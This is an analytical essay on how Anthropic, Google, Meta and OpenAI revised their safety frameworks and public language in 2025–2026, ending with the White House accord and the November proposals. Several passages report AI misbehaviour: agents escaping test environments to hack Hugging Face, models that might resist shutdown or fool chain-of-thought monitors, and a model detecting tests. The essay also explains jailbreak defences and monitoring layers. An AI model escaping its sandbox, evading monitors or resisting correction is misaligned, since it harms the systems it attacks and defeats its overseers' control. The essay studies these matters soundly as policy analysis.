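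Anthropic first switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model was capable enough to require them, though it had not established that it was. The safeguards meant extra work and some inconvenience for customers, and the added protection might have been unnecessary. Two months earlier, Anthropic had made a submission that barely mentioned safety.

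Anthropic (2026) still keeps on its policy page the plan for these safeguards that it published in October 2024. It has four layers:

- Access controls vary the safeguards according to who is using the model, so that vetted researchers can do legitimate work that the system would otherwise block.
- Classifiers, which are separate AI models, check each request and read the answer while the main model is still producing it, so they can stop a dangerous answer partway through.
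- Slower monitoring looks for misuse afterwards. A small, cheap model scans the conversations and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model.
- A rapid response team looks for new jailbreaks, meaning tricks that get past the safeguards, and retrains the classifiers to catch them.

In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that a newer version of this system also monitored the model's internal activity, and that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak against it, meaning one trick that works on almost any forbidden question.

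On 14 May 2025, just before activating ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed its security requirements, which are meant to protect the model's weights from theft. The requirements already didn't cover "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a capable foreign intelligence service. Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It argued that a biological attack was more likely to come from a jailbreak that many people could use than from a stolen model, and that few employees were capable of stealing one.

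The argument is plausible for biological terrorism, the danger that ASL-3 mainly addresses. It is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's March warning to Washington about model theft, because a spy on the staff is one of the more obvious ways for a state to steal a model. Anthropic's national security language about theft was stronger than its practice, though its practice against biological misuse got stricter that same spring.

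### The promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pausing training, delaying release, or both if it could not meet the requirements for the next safety level. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming similar proposals from the British government, called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

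Anthropic had started loosening the details of its scaling policy before the US election. In October 2024 it stopped automatically requiring stronger safeguards for models that could survive and copy themselves, half a year before OpenAI made a similar change. That ability became a "checkpoint" that would prompt more tests. Anthropic also admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and the new version of the policy allowed six months. It gave a sensible reason, that short deadlines led to rushed tests, but it had still relaxed a rule after failing to meet it.

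Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect by May 2025, the company tested whether a model was close to a capability threshold. If the model was far enough below the threshold, the existing safeguards were sufficient. If it had passed the threshold, Anthropic needed the ASL-3 safeguards before it could store or release the model. But if those safeguards were not ready in time, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", which might or might not involve a delay.

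On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for models able to do much of the work of AI research. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of misalignment. The company added that confidently ruling out a crossing was "increasingly difficult" and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the danger of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models at this level.

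Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, replaced the old rules on 24 February.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | no storage or release past a threshold, with an allowance for interim measures | a promised delay only in two competitive situations |
| Safeguards for future models | specified by safety level | a "strong argument" for safety, recommended to the whole industry |
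| Regular publications | reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| Outside review | expert input on assessments | a full public review if a highly capable model's report has major redactions |

The policy now has two sets of measures. Anthropic plans to carry out the first set, which includes keeping its ASL-3 protections or better ones, whatever its competitors do. The second set contains measures that Anthropic thinks every developer should adopt, but it wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

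Under the revised scaling policy, Anthropic promises a delay in two situations. If it has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, Anthropic will hold the model back until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments of their own, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as safe as they are.

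That leaves out a close race against careless competitors, the situation Anthropic wrote the new version for. Anthropic also judges for itself whether the conditions hold, and it conceded that it will often lack the information to know. With OpenAI and Google close behind or ahead on many tasks, neither condition looked likely to be met in 2026.

The language shows little of this, and someone who tracked only the vocabulary would have concluded that Anthropic had become more cautious. Anthropic defined catastrophic risks as the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". OpenAI had removed existential risk from its own definition ten months earlier. Anthropic also gave AI sabotage its own threshold and described models that might manipulate the training of their successors or the evidence about their safety.

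#### Anthropic's reasons and the replies

Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. The old policy aimed to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptably low whatever other developers did, but the public faces the combined risk from all models. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

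Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon that month, but its stated reasons concern competitors and don't mention the government's demands. The timing alone is weak evidence of a connection.

The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction, warned in its *AI Safety Newsletter #69* of a "vicious cycle" in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development gives every company a reason to loosen further. On this view, one company's pause may still achieve little on its own, but loosening its commitments also weakens everyone else's promises, an effect that Anthropic's argument leaves out. That effect could be large in Anthropic's case. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes that frameworks of this type have become a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU.

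Critics and defenders also disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026) described the old rule as a "hard stop requirement". Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, disputed such descriptions in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

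Before the rewrite, a critic had made nearly the same observation but drawn the opposite conclusion. In *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the critic argued that the policy did not strictly require a pause, that Anthropic probably wouldn't pause in practice, and that its presentation of the policy had therefore been "misleading in practice".

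Karnofsky and this critic read the old policy more accurately than Tech Newsday does. It allowed Anthropic to drop a commitment if circumstances changed, and it allowed interim measures. But the first provision also weakens Anthropic's defence. If the company could already drop a commitment when its rivals refused to match it, it did not need to drop this one before that happened. Under the old policy, it would have had to announce an exception for a particular model at the time and explain why. That would have been embarrassing, and the promise got much of its force from the prospect of that embarrassment.

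The best argument for withdrawing a promise early is that it is more honest than letting people rely on the promise and then breaking it under pressure. This is a decent reason and fits the policy's new emphasis on candour. Anthropic promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if other companies' models make the added risk small. If comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The trust is a group of outsiders who have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose members of its board.

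The new policy therefore has more procedure and fewer firm limits on what the company may build. Anthropic described the goals in its roadmap as "not hard commitments". By April it had met two of them, launching some ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report about data retention. Both may be useful, but a company can complete them without making any model safer.

#### Later versions and a model held back

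Anthropic revised the policy again on 2 April 2026. Version 3.1 clarified when a model counts as highly capable. Anthropic had described a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, but Anthropic explained that it meant doubling the overall rate of AI progress. That is probably harder to achieve, since researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for computers.

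In version 3.1, Anthropic also clarified that it remained free to pause "in any circumstances" it deemed appropriate, and pointed out that it always had been. Outsiders can hold a company only to what it has promised, so the clarification restored nothing that the rewrite had removed.

At the end of April, version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and made Anthropic's choice of reviewers subject to the trust's approval. In May, version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July.

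Some of the firmer duties had meanwhile moved to the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published in December 2025 to meet California's new law on frontier AI and other legal requirements. It covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, harmful manipulation, and "AI sabotage and loss of control". The RSP remains voluntary, and none of the four capability thresholds in version 3.0 concerns cyberattacks.

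Even so, Anthropic held back a model in spring 2026 because of a cyber risk, weeks after giving up its promise to pause. Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could fix the flaws before attackers found them.

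## Google's and Meta's rewritten principles and safety frameworks

On 4 February 2025, a week before Vance spoke in Paris, Google's blog post *Responsible AI* withdrew a promise not to build weapons and announced the company's first safeguards against AI models that deliberately undermine human control. The change in principles alone would suggest that Google now worried less about danger, and the change in its safety framework alone would suggest the opposite. OpenAI also wrote differently for officials and engineers that spring, but in separate documents a month apart. Meta wrote about catastrophe in its safety framework but about opportunity and China in its public arguments.

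### The end of the weapons pledge

When Google published its first AI principles in 2018, it called them "concrete standards" that would govern its research and business decisions. It set out seven objectives, starting with social benefit, the avoidance of unfair bias, and safety. It then listed four kinds of technology that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
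- weapons, and anything else whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

In the same text, Google said it would continue working with the armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

The 2025 version of Google's *AI Principles* has three principles, starting with "Bold innovation", and no list of excluded uses. Google still wants to avoid unfair bias. It also kept the test that likely benefits should substantially outweigh foreseeable risks, but moved it from the objective on social benefit to the principle on innovation. Google now says that its oversight, "due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" should align with "user goals", international law and human rights.

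NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". That is harsh, but the new wording is certainly harder to enforce. If a company promises not to build weapons and then builds one, critics can point to the weapon. It is much harder to show that a feedback mechanism was badly aligned. (In the blog post, Google said it would "stay consistent with" international law and human rights, which is firmer, but it left that phrase out of the principles.)

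Google explained the change by citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". It wanted democracies to lead, and it wanted companies and governments that share their values to build AI that "supports national security". *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), an AFP report published by Fortune, noted that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had attended Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier. The new administration may well have influenced the timing. But Google published the principles before Vance's speech and two days before the White House asked for comments on its action plan, so it was not responding to either.

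Two weeks later, the Office of Senator Markey (2025) posted a letter to Pichai that accused Google of reversing its "safety and ethical commitments". This is an unusual use of "safety", because a weapon that works as its buyer intended is neither an accident nor a case of misalignment. The deletion is good evidence about what Google might sell and to whom, but not about whether the company feared losing control of its models.

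Google's military work became more prominent. On 1 May 2026 the US Department of War named Google among eight companies with agreements to supply AI for classified networks (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026). Alex Turner, a researcher who had fought the deal from inside the company, left over it. His *Why I Left Google DeepMind* recounts that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, insisted that the AI principles "haven't changed". That can't be true of the 2018 text, although Hassabis may have had the 2025 version in mind. In October a research engineer, Sofia Liguori, also resigned. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) stresses that she left over existing military contracts, not "speculative fears of an AI apocalypse".

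None of this proves that Google has done something the old list would have forbidden, since a classified network can be used for logistics as well as targeting. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) uses records that The Intercept sued to obtain, and describes close ties between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as well.

### Four versions of the Frontier Safety Framework

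Google's frontier safety framework depends on "Critical Capability Levels". To set one, staff work out how a model could cause severe harm and then identify the minimum abilities it would need to do so. They test models at intervals they hope are short enough to give a warning before a model reaches that level.

Every capability level in the first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, concerned misuse. Even for a model that could acquire money, rent computers and run copies of itself, the danger Google described was use by bad actors. Google listed "misaligned AI" only as a topic for future work.

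Google took up the topic nine months later in version 2.0, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). It added a section on "deceptive alignment", by which it meant the risk that AI systems purposefully undermine human control, and it defined two levels:

- At level 1, a model understands its own situation well enough, and can evade basic oversight well enough, that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control. The remedy is a second system that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and looks for signs of scheming.
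- At level 2, Google cannot rule this out even with the monitor running. It had no remedy for this, and said it was researching one.

Google did not say how likely any of this was, but it published the section a week before the AI Action Summit, whose organisers had pushed such subjects off the main programme. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reported it as an announcement made ahead of the summit. Pichai's speech in Paris was titled *The AI Action Summit: A golden age of innovation*.

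Google left misalignment out of its March 2025 submission to the White House. But Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), published on 18 April for a reporting scheme that the G7 countries set up, described the company's deceptive alignment levels, so Google was evidently willing to raise the subject with governments.

#### A louder announcement than the text

In September 2025, Google reversed the usual contrast between bland public wording and frank technical documents. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that version 3.0 would address misaligned models that might interfere with their operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut down their operations". Axios put this risk in its headline, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

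Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) is itself more tentative and does not mention shutdown. Google labelled the misalignment section "illustrative only" and set no criteria for deciding when the risk is acceptable. In February it had called monitoring a model's reasoning "an effective mitigation", but version 3.0 called it "one possible mitigation" that Google "may" apply.

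Google made a firmer change in how it treats models that can speed up AI research, which it had previously considered a misuse problem. In version 3.0 it recognised that they might also act against their developers, and it required a safety case, a written argument that the risks are acceptably low, before using them on a large scale inside the company. Google also added a level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework.

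Google DeepMind released version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. It merged the misalignment and AI research categories and kept misalignment level 1 almost word for word under a new name, "Stealth and Situational Awareness". Once a model reaches that level, Google must periodically assess the misalignment risk, and an internal body must find the remaining risk acceptable before any general release or high-risk internal use. This is the strongest rule on misalignment in any of the framework's four versions.

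But Google put it in a new lower tier of "tracked" levels, which don't require a safety case. The tier is for harm that is "significant but not severe", an odd description of what could happen if a model significantly undermined human control. Google also removed the old level 2, and the higher levels in the merged category now depend only on how much a model contributes to AI research. So a model that was excellent at fooling its monitors but mediocre at research would never leave the lower tier. Perhaps no such model will exist, since both abilities depend on general reasoning, but Google does not argue this.

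*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI staff member, welcomed the new tier because it makes Google act before a risk becomes severe. The reviewer thought the stealth level was arguably the most important one to get right, but found its definition "notably vague", with no indication of which tests would show that a model had reached it. The reviewer also complained that Google does not identify who can block a release. Google (2026), a progress report from February, names a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases, but the framework refers only to "the appropriate governance function".

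| Version | Misalignment | If safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | future work | Google "would put on hold" development or deployment, or add other protocols |
| 2.0, February 2025 | exploratory section with two levels | the response "may involve" a hold on either |
| 3.0, September 2025 | separate section, "illustrative only" | release waits for approval; no mention of a hold on development |
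| 3.1, April 2026 | merged with AI research; one level, with required assessments | as in 3.0 |

Google added misalignment to its framework and never removed it, but it weakened its promise to stop development. Poor protection against theft could still block further development under the later versions, but those versions also allow Google to judge its security adequate if it matches what other companies do. Anthropic's 2026 policy also discusses loss of control more fully but makes a weaker commitment to pause.

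Google also takes competitors into account. In version 2.0 of its safety framework, published two months before OpenAI's clause on rivals, it warned that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In version 3.0, Google replaced that warning with a less visible provision that allows staff to count a release as adding little risk if equally capable public models have few safeguards.

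Google kept the word "safety" and added "security." In February 2025 it referred to "Frontier AI Safety Frameworks" and called the safety of frontier AI a global public good. By September it was writing "Safety and Security" in both phrases. Google was already discussing innovation in May 2024, under Biden, when it considered it "crucial" to balance risk reduction against access and innovation.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late model card

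Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card. An executive told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. Google published a short card on 16 April, and outside experts complained that it contained very little about safety tests.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They objected that the public could not see test results in time. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter, and Time magazine reported it. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK institute, but this mostly did not address the complaint about when the public could see the results.

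The "experimental" label also exposed a weakness in the framework. Under version 2.0, a model that had reached a critical level needed an approved safety case before "general availability", which Google defined as public release for production use without significant restrictions. Google could therefore release such a model to the public, call it experimental, and argue that the rule did not yet apply. There is no evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached a critical level, so Google probably did not break the rule. In version 3.0, less than a month after the lawmakers' letter, Google extended the requirement to "external deployments". This was an improvement, whether or not the letter prompted it. But the framework still set no deadline for publishing a model card, which was what the lawmakers had complained about.

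### Meta's catastrophic outcomes and personal superintelligence

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, the day before Google's announcements. METR (2025), a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, soon included it in a comparison of such documents. Meta started with catastrophic outcomes from cyberattacks and from chemical or biological weapons, then worked back to what a model would have to do to bring them about. Meta would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable one of these outcomes. If a model would help substantially without being enough, Meta would keep it in-house until safeguards reduced the risk. The second rule matters more for Meta than it would for OpenAI, because Meta had usually let anyone download its models' weights, and nobody can recall a model after that.

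Meta's framework had no category for a model that acts against its developers. In February 2025, Meta described harm in stronger terms than Google did, using "catastrophic" where Google used "severe", but it covered fewer kinds of danger. A company's use of "catastrophic" is therefore a poor guide to whether it is thinking about loss of control.

That March, Meta defended open models to the White House as a means of beating China. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had made a version of this argument in an open letter in July 2024. Platformer pointed out that Meta didn't mention that researchers had used its open Llama model to build applications for the Chinese military. This military use doesn't refute Meta's argument, since China had good open models of its own by then, but it does show that the same model can serve both national advantage and hostile use.

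On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published another letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wanted everyone to have an AI that was far more capable than a human and would help them pursue their own goals, and he contrasted this with companies that wanted to automate all valuable work. He didn't mention China, biological weapons or the framework. In the two sentences he wrote about safety, he expected "novel safety concerns" and promised to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

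Those last words conflict with what Meta had told the White House in March. If America needs open models to beat China, a company that closes its best ones is helping China win. Zuckerberg could answer that the March argument was about government restrictions and that a company should be free to choose, which is consistent. But then the argument was for Meta's freedom more than for openness. (Meta had also declined to sign the EU's code of practice that month.)

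In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, but did not publish its weights. At the same time, it replaced its Frontier AI Framework with an Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which added loss of control to the existing list of cyber, chemical and biological risks. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found that Muse Spark recognised when it was being tested more often than any model the group had examined before. This makes the model's good behaviour in tests a less reliable guide to its behaviour in use, because a model may act differently when it does not detect a test. Meta reported the finding but decided it was not a reason to delay the release.

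## The return of catastrophic-risk language in 2026

When Meta added loss of control to its safety framework in April 2026, American officials were still writing about AI mainly in terms of innovation and cybersecurity. By the end of September, Anthropic had warned prospective investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". President Trump had dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX", but he had also signed a document in which six companies promised to monitor the "alignment" of their models.

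Catastrophic-risk language had never quite disappeared. On 26 January Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the imminent risks of AI. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommended it to Fortune's readers more for its remedies than for its warnings. A month later, although Amodei was sounding more alarmed, Anthropic dropped most of its promise to pause. Over the summer, people who had been quieter about these risks spoke up about them, including Altman and more than a thousand employees of AI companies.

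### Early access in June

In May 2026 CAISI extended its testing agreements to more developers. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) called the tests national security reviews. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that asked AI companies in general to give the government early access to their models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that he had postponed similar guidance in May, and that the final version cut the voluntary review from 90 days to 30. Politico, quoted by Semafor, called the change the AI industry's "latest victory" over heavier oversight.

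The administration presented all this as innovation policy. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) called Trump "the most forward leaning President on innovation in American history" and credited him with eliminating Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies". Biden had required developers to report the results of their own safety tests. Trump's request was voluntary, but it was for the models themselves, from which officials can learn much more.

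OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, that week. Khan's (2026) close reading for the Institute for Security + Technology, which has the same title, describes the plan as a proposal for how the US should govern its most capable systems. Altman was meeting congressional leaders at the time, and members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had a bipartisan draft bill. (Khan dates the executive order a day earlier than Semafor does.) A year earlier, Altman had proposed no regulation in his written statement to the Senate. OpenAI was now offering a federal framework, though the plan's title still used the language of 2025, when the company wrote mostly about democratic AI.

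That month, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions were too slow to keep up with AI. He compared them to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree while an army cuts down his forest. He wrote that AI had taken only four years to go from struggling with a single line of code to doing most of the programming at the leading developers.

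### Agents outside their test environments

In July, AI agents escaped the closed environments where developers were testing them and broke into other organisations' systems. The best-known victim was Hugging Face. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in early August that OpenAI had explained how several of its agents coordinated during that incident, and that more hacks by agents had come to light. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, said that other agents had interacted with US government websites in ways their developers did not expect.

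These incidents made loss of control much easier to discuss in security language because there was now an adversary. The break-in at Hugging Face had a victim and an intruder like any other cyberattack, except that the intruder was a model whose owner had not told it to attack. Officials who had no patience for talk of extinction could still recognise a hack, and so could lawyers. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action in which the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of violating a computer fraud law and argue that the agents' autonomy is not a sufficient defence.

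On 4 August the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large developers to clear up confusion about how it would regulate frontier models. Nolan reported that smaller developers were unhappy that the rulebook was private. Vance had warned in Paris that safety rules could favour incumbents, but the administration was now discussing its rules privately with them.

### The employees' letter

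On 28 July, employees of the frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,100 people signed at first, and the number later reached 1,386. The argument has four steps:

1. The leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.
2. If they succeed, capabilities may advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".
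3. Society may therefore need a way to buy time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.
4. Nobody yet has the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They did not ask for a pause. A government could agree to everything in the letter and never use the tools, and an employee who opposed slowing down could sign it as insurance. One person who added a comment warned that the effort would work only internationally and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

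The employees reversed the usual argument about competition. Companies had cited China in their 2025 submissions to the White House as a reason for lighter rules, more exports or free use of copyrighted work. The employees argued that competition prevented anyone from being careful. Their letter was also mainly about losing control of AI, a subject most companies had left out of their submissions.

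Three weeks later, OpenAI announced new safeguards and a training pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The title combined the employees' word, "pacing," with the cyber vocabulary that officials already accepted.

### A resignation, the Security Council and a share prospectus

Early in September, Jacob Coxon, a little-known Anthropic engineer, resigned in a post on X and called for a pause to keep "superhuman" systems from escaping their makers' control. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI then echoed the call to slow down, according to *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk also backed the call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

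In 2026, Amodei and Altman said that the most advanced American models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing before release. They made the case in essays, in posts and in speeches to the United Nations, and Altman attended a Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September. In May 2025 he had called required government approval "disastrous". A government can require testing without gaining the power to block a model, but that spring OpenAI had wanted testing to be voluntary too.

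OpenAI also kept a voluntary option open, promising in a September policy statement to develop standards with other frontier labs "with or without government support". It also wanted international agreement on "when and how development should slow or stop". The statement quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had called for "extreme caution" because of the rapid rise of machine intelligence and the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. OpenAI had treated self-improvement as one of three technical categories in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, but now treated it as a reason to consider stopping development.

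At the end of the month, the press obtained Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company gives prospective investors before selling shares to the public. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a Reuters account in which the company described a path to a value of more than $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Companies fill prospectuses with warnings partly because investors can sue them for omitting a known danger. Anthropic may therefore have included the sentence partly for legal protection, which makes it weak evidence of how likely the company thinks a catastrophe is. It is better evidence that Anthropic does not use this language only for effect, since false statements in a prospectus, unlike most false statements in an essay, carry legal penalties. Duball reports that Anthropic also told investors in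 the document that "errors, misalignment, or security exploits" in autonomous models could have real-world consequences. Anthropic had been much vaguer about misalignment when it wrote to the White House in March 2025.

### The 308-word accord

Trump hosted the companies at the White House on 29 September, and he and six of their leaders signed a one-page agreement. Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", but the document is headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip company Nvidia. Microsoft, which had a testing agreement with CAISI, was not among them.

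Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. It will monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It will also make sure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team will check that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
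3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The text marked a real change in what this administration was willing to sign. When the Commerce Department described CAISI's tasks in June 2025, it mentioned covert, malicious behaviour only in connection with adversaries' systems. The president later signed a text about American models that might break into systems on their own, and it openly used the word "alignment". (Duball's version of the clause says "intended ways", an obvious error, since companies would then have to stop their models from doing as they are told.) The promise also covers training, which matters because agents had already caused damage before being released.

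The rest of the accord resembles how public companies oversee their accounts, with internal controls, an internal audit team, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. That system sometimes fails, but it relies on detailed accounting standards and on laws that punish fraud. The accord has no equivalent of either. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what it intends, so a developer with lax but reliable controls could pass.

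None of the accord's four layers limits what a company may build, which makes it weaker than the Seoul commitments of 2024, in which every signatory except Nvidia had promised to hold back a model whose risks it could not contain. The signatories also declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The employees had argued in July that no company could slow down safely by itself, and the accord does not solve that problem.

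Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The agreement sets no penalty for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) pointed out. Amodei and Zuckerberg each described it as "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility", which Basu took to mean that Sacks considered the job done. The agreement mentions possible future "laws or regulations", so it can be read either as a first step or as the finished job.

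#### "Super Intelligence" and the hoax

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an executive order directing the federal government to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", and he asked Congress to put the new term into law. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

People who write about catastrophic risk use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human, which don't clearly exist yet. Zuckerberg used it in roughly that sense in his 2025 letter. The administration uses it for all AI, including the AI behind America.gov, a website for federal services that Trump launched that morning. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains to readers of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that the term "refers broadly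 to AI". This broader usage will also make word counts misleading, because "superintelligence" will become far more common in official texts from late 2026 and almost none of the increase will reflect concern about systems more capable than humans.

Days earlier, the Associated Press had reported that Trump rejected new regulation and called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. He later posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". These statements are partly consistent with the accord, which deals with hacking and with biological and chemical threats. A person can take those threats seriously while dismissing extinction as fiction. Trump's remarks to reporters after the signing also suggest that he was thinking of misuse. He expected people to use frontier models for good, and said that when they didn't, "we are going to nab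 them", with the help of the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. That approach works against criminals but not against a model that misbehaves without being told to, a case that the first layer of the accord does cover.

The companies changed their tone for the occasion, but less than they had in 2025. Huang said that trust and innovation did not conflict and that "safety is how trust is earned". His remarks resembled Peter Kyle's argument in Munich and differed sharply from Vance's speech in Paris. Amodei spoke of "very real risks" and said in the same appearance that he wanted the US to "win safely".

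#### Reactions and deadlines

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path towards self-regulation but said it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that it was "no substitute for hard law" and gave companies a lot of freedom. He also worried about timing, because developers now produced new generations of models within weeks. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers.

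The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim to" hold a board committee meeting about compliance.

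The dates let outsiders check, at least in part, whether the companies keep their promise. But the companies will hire their auditors a month before they must have standards to audit against, and the audits themselves have no deadline. The commitments also remain voluntary.

### The November proposals

On 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI each published a plan for limiting the development of AI. Both plans went well beyond the accord.

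In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law for frontier developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause. In March 2025, Anthropic had supported mandatory testing only if evidence showed that AI systems posed critical national security risks. Amodei's 2026 proposal dropped that condition and added the government's power to block risky training.

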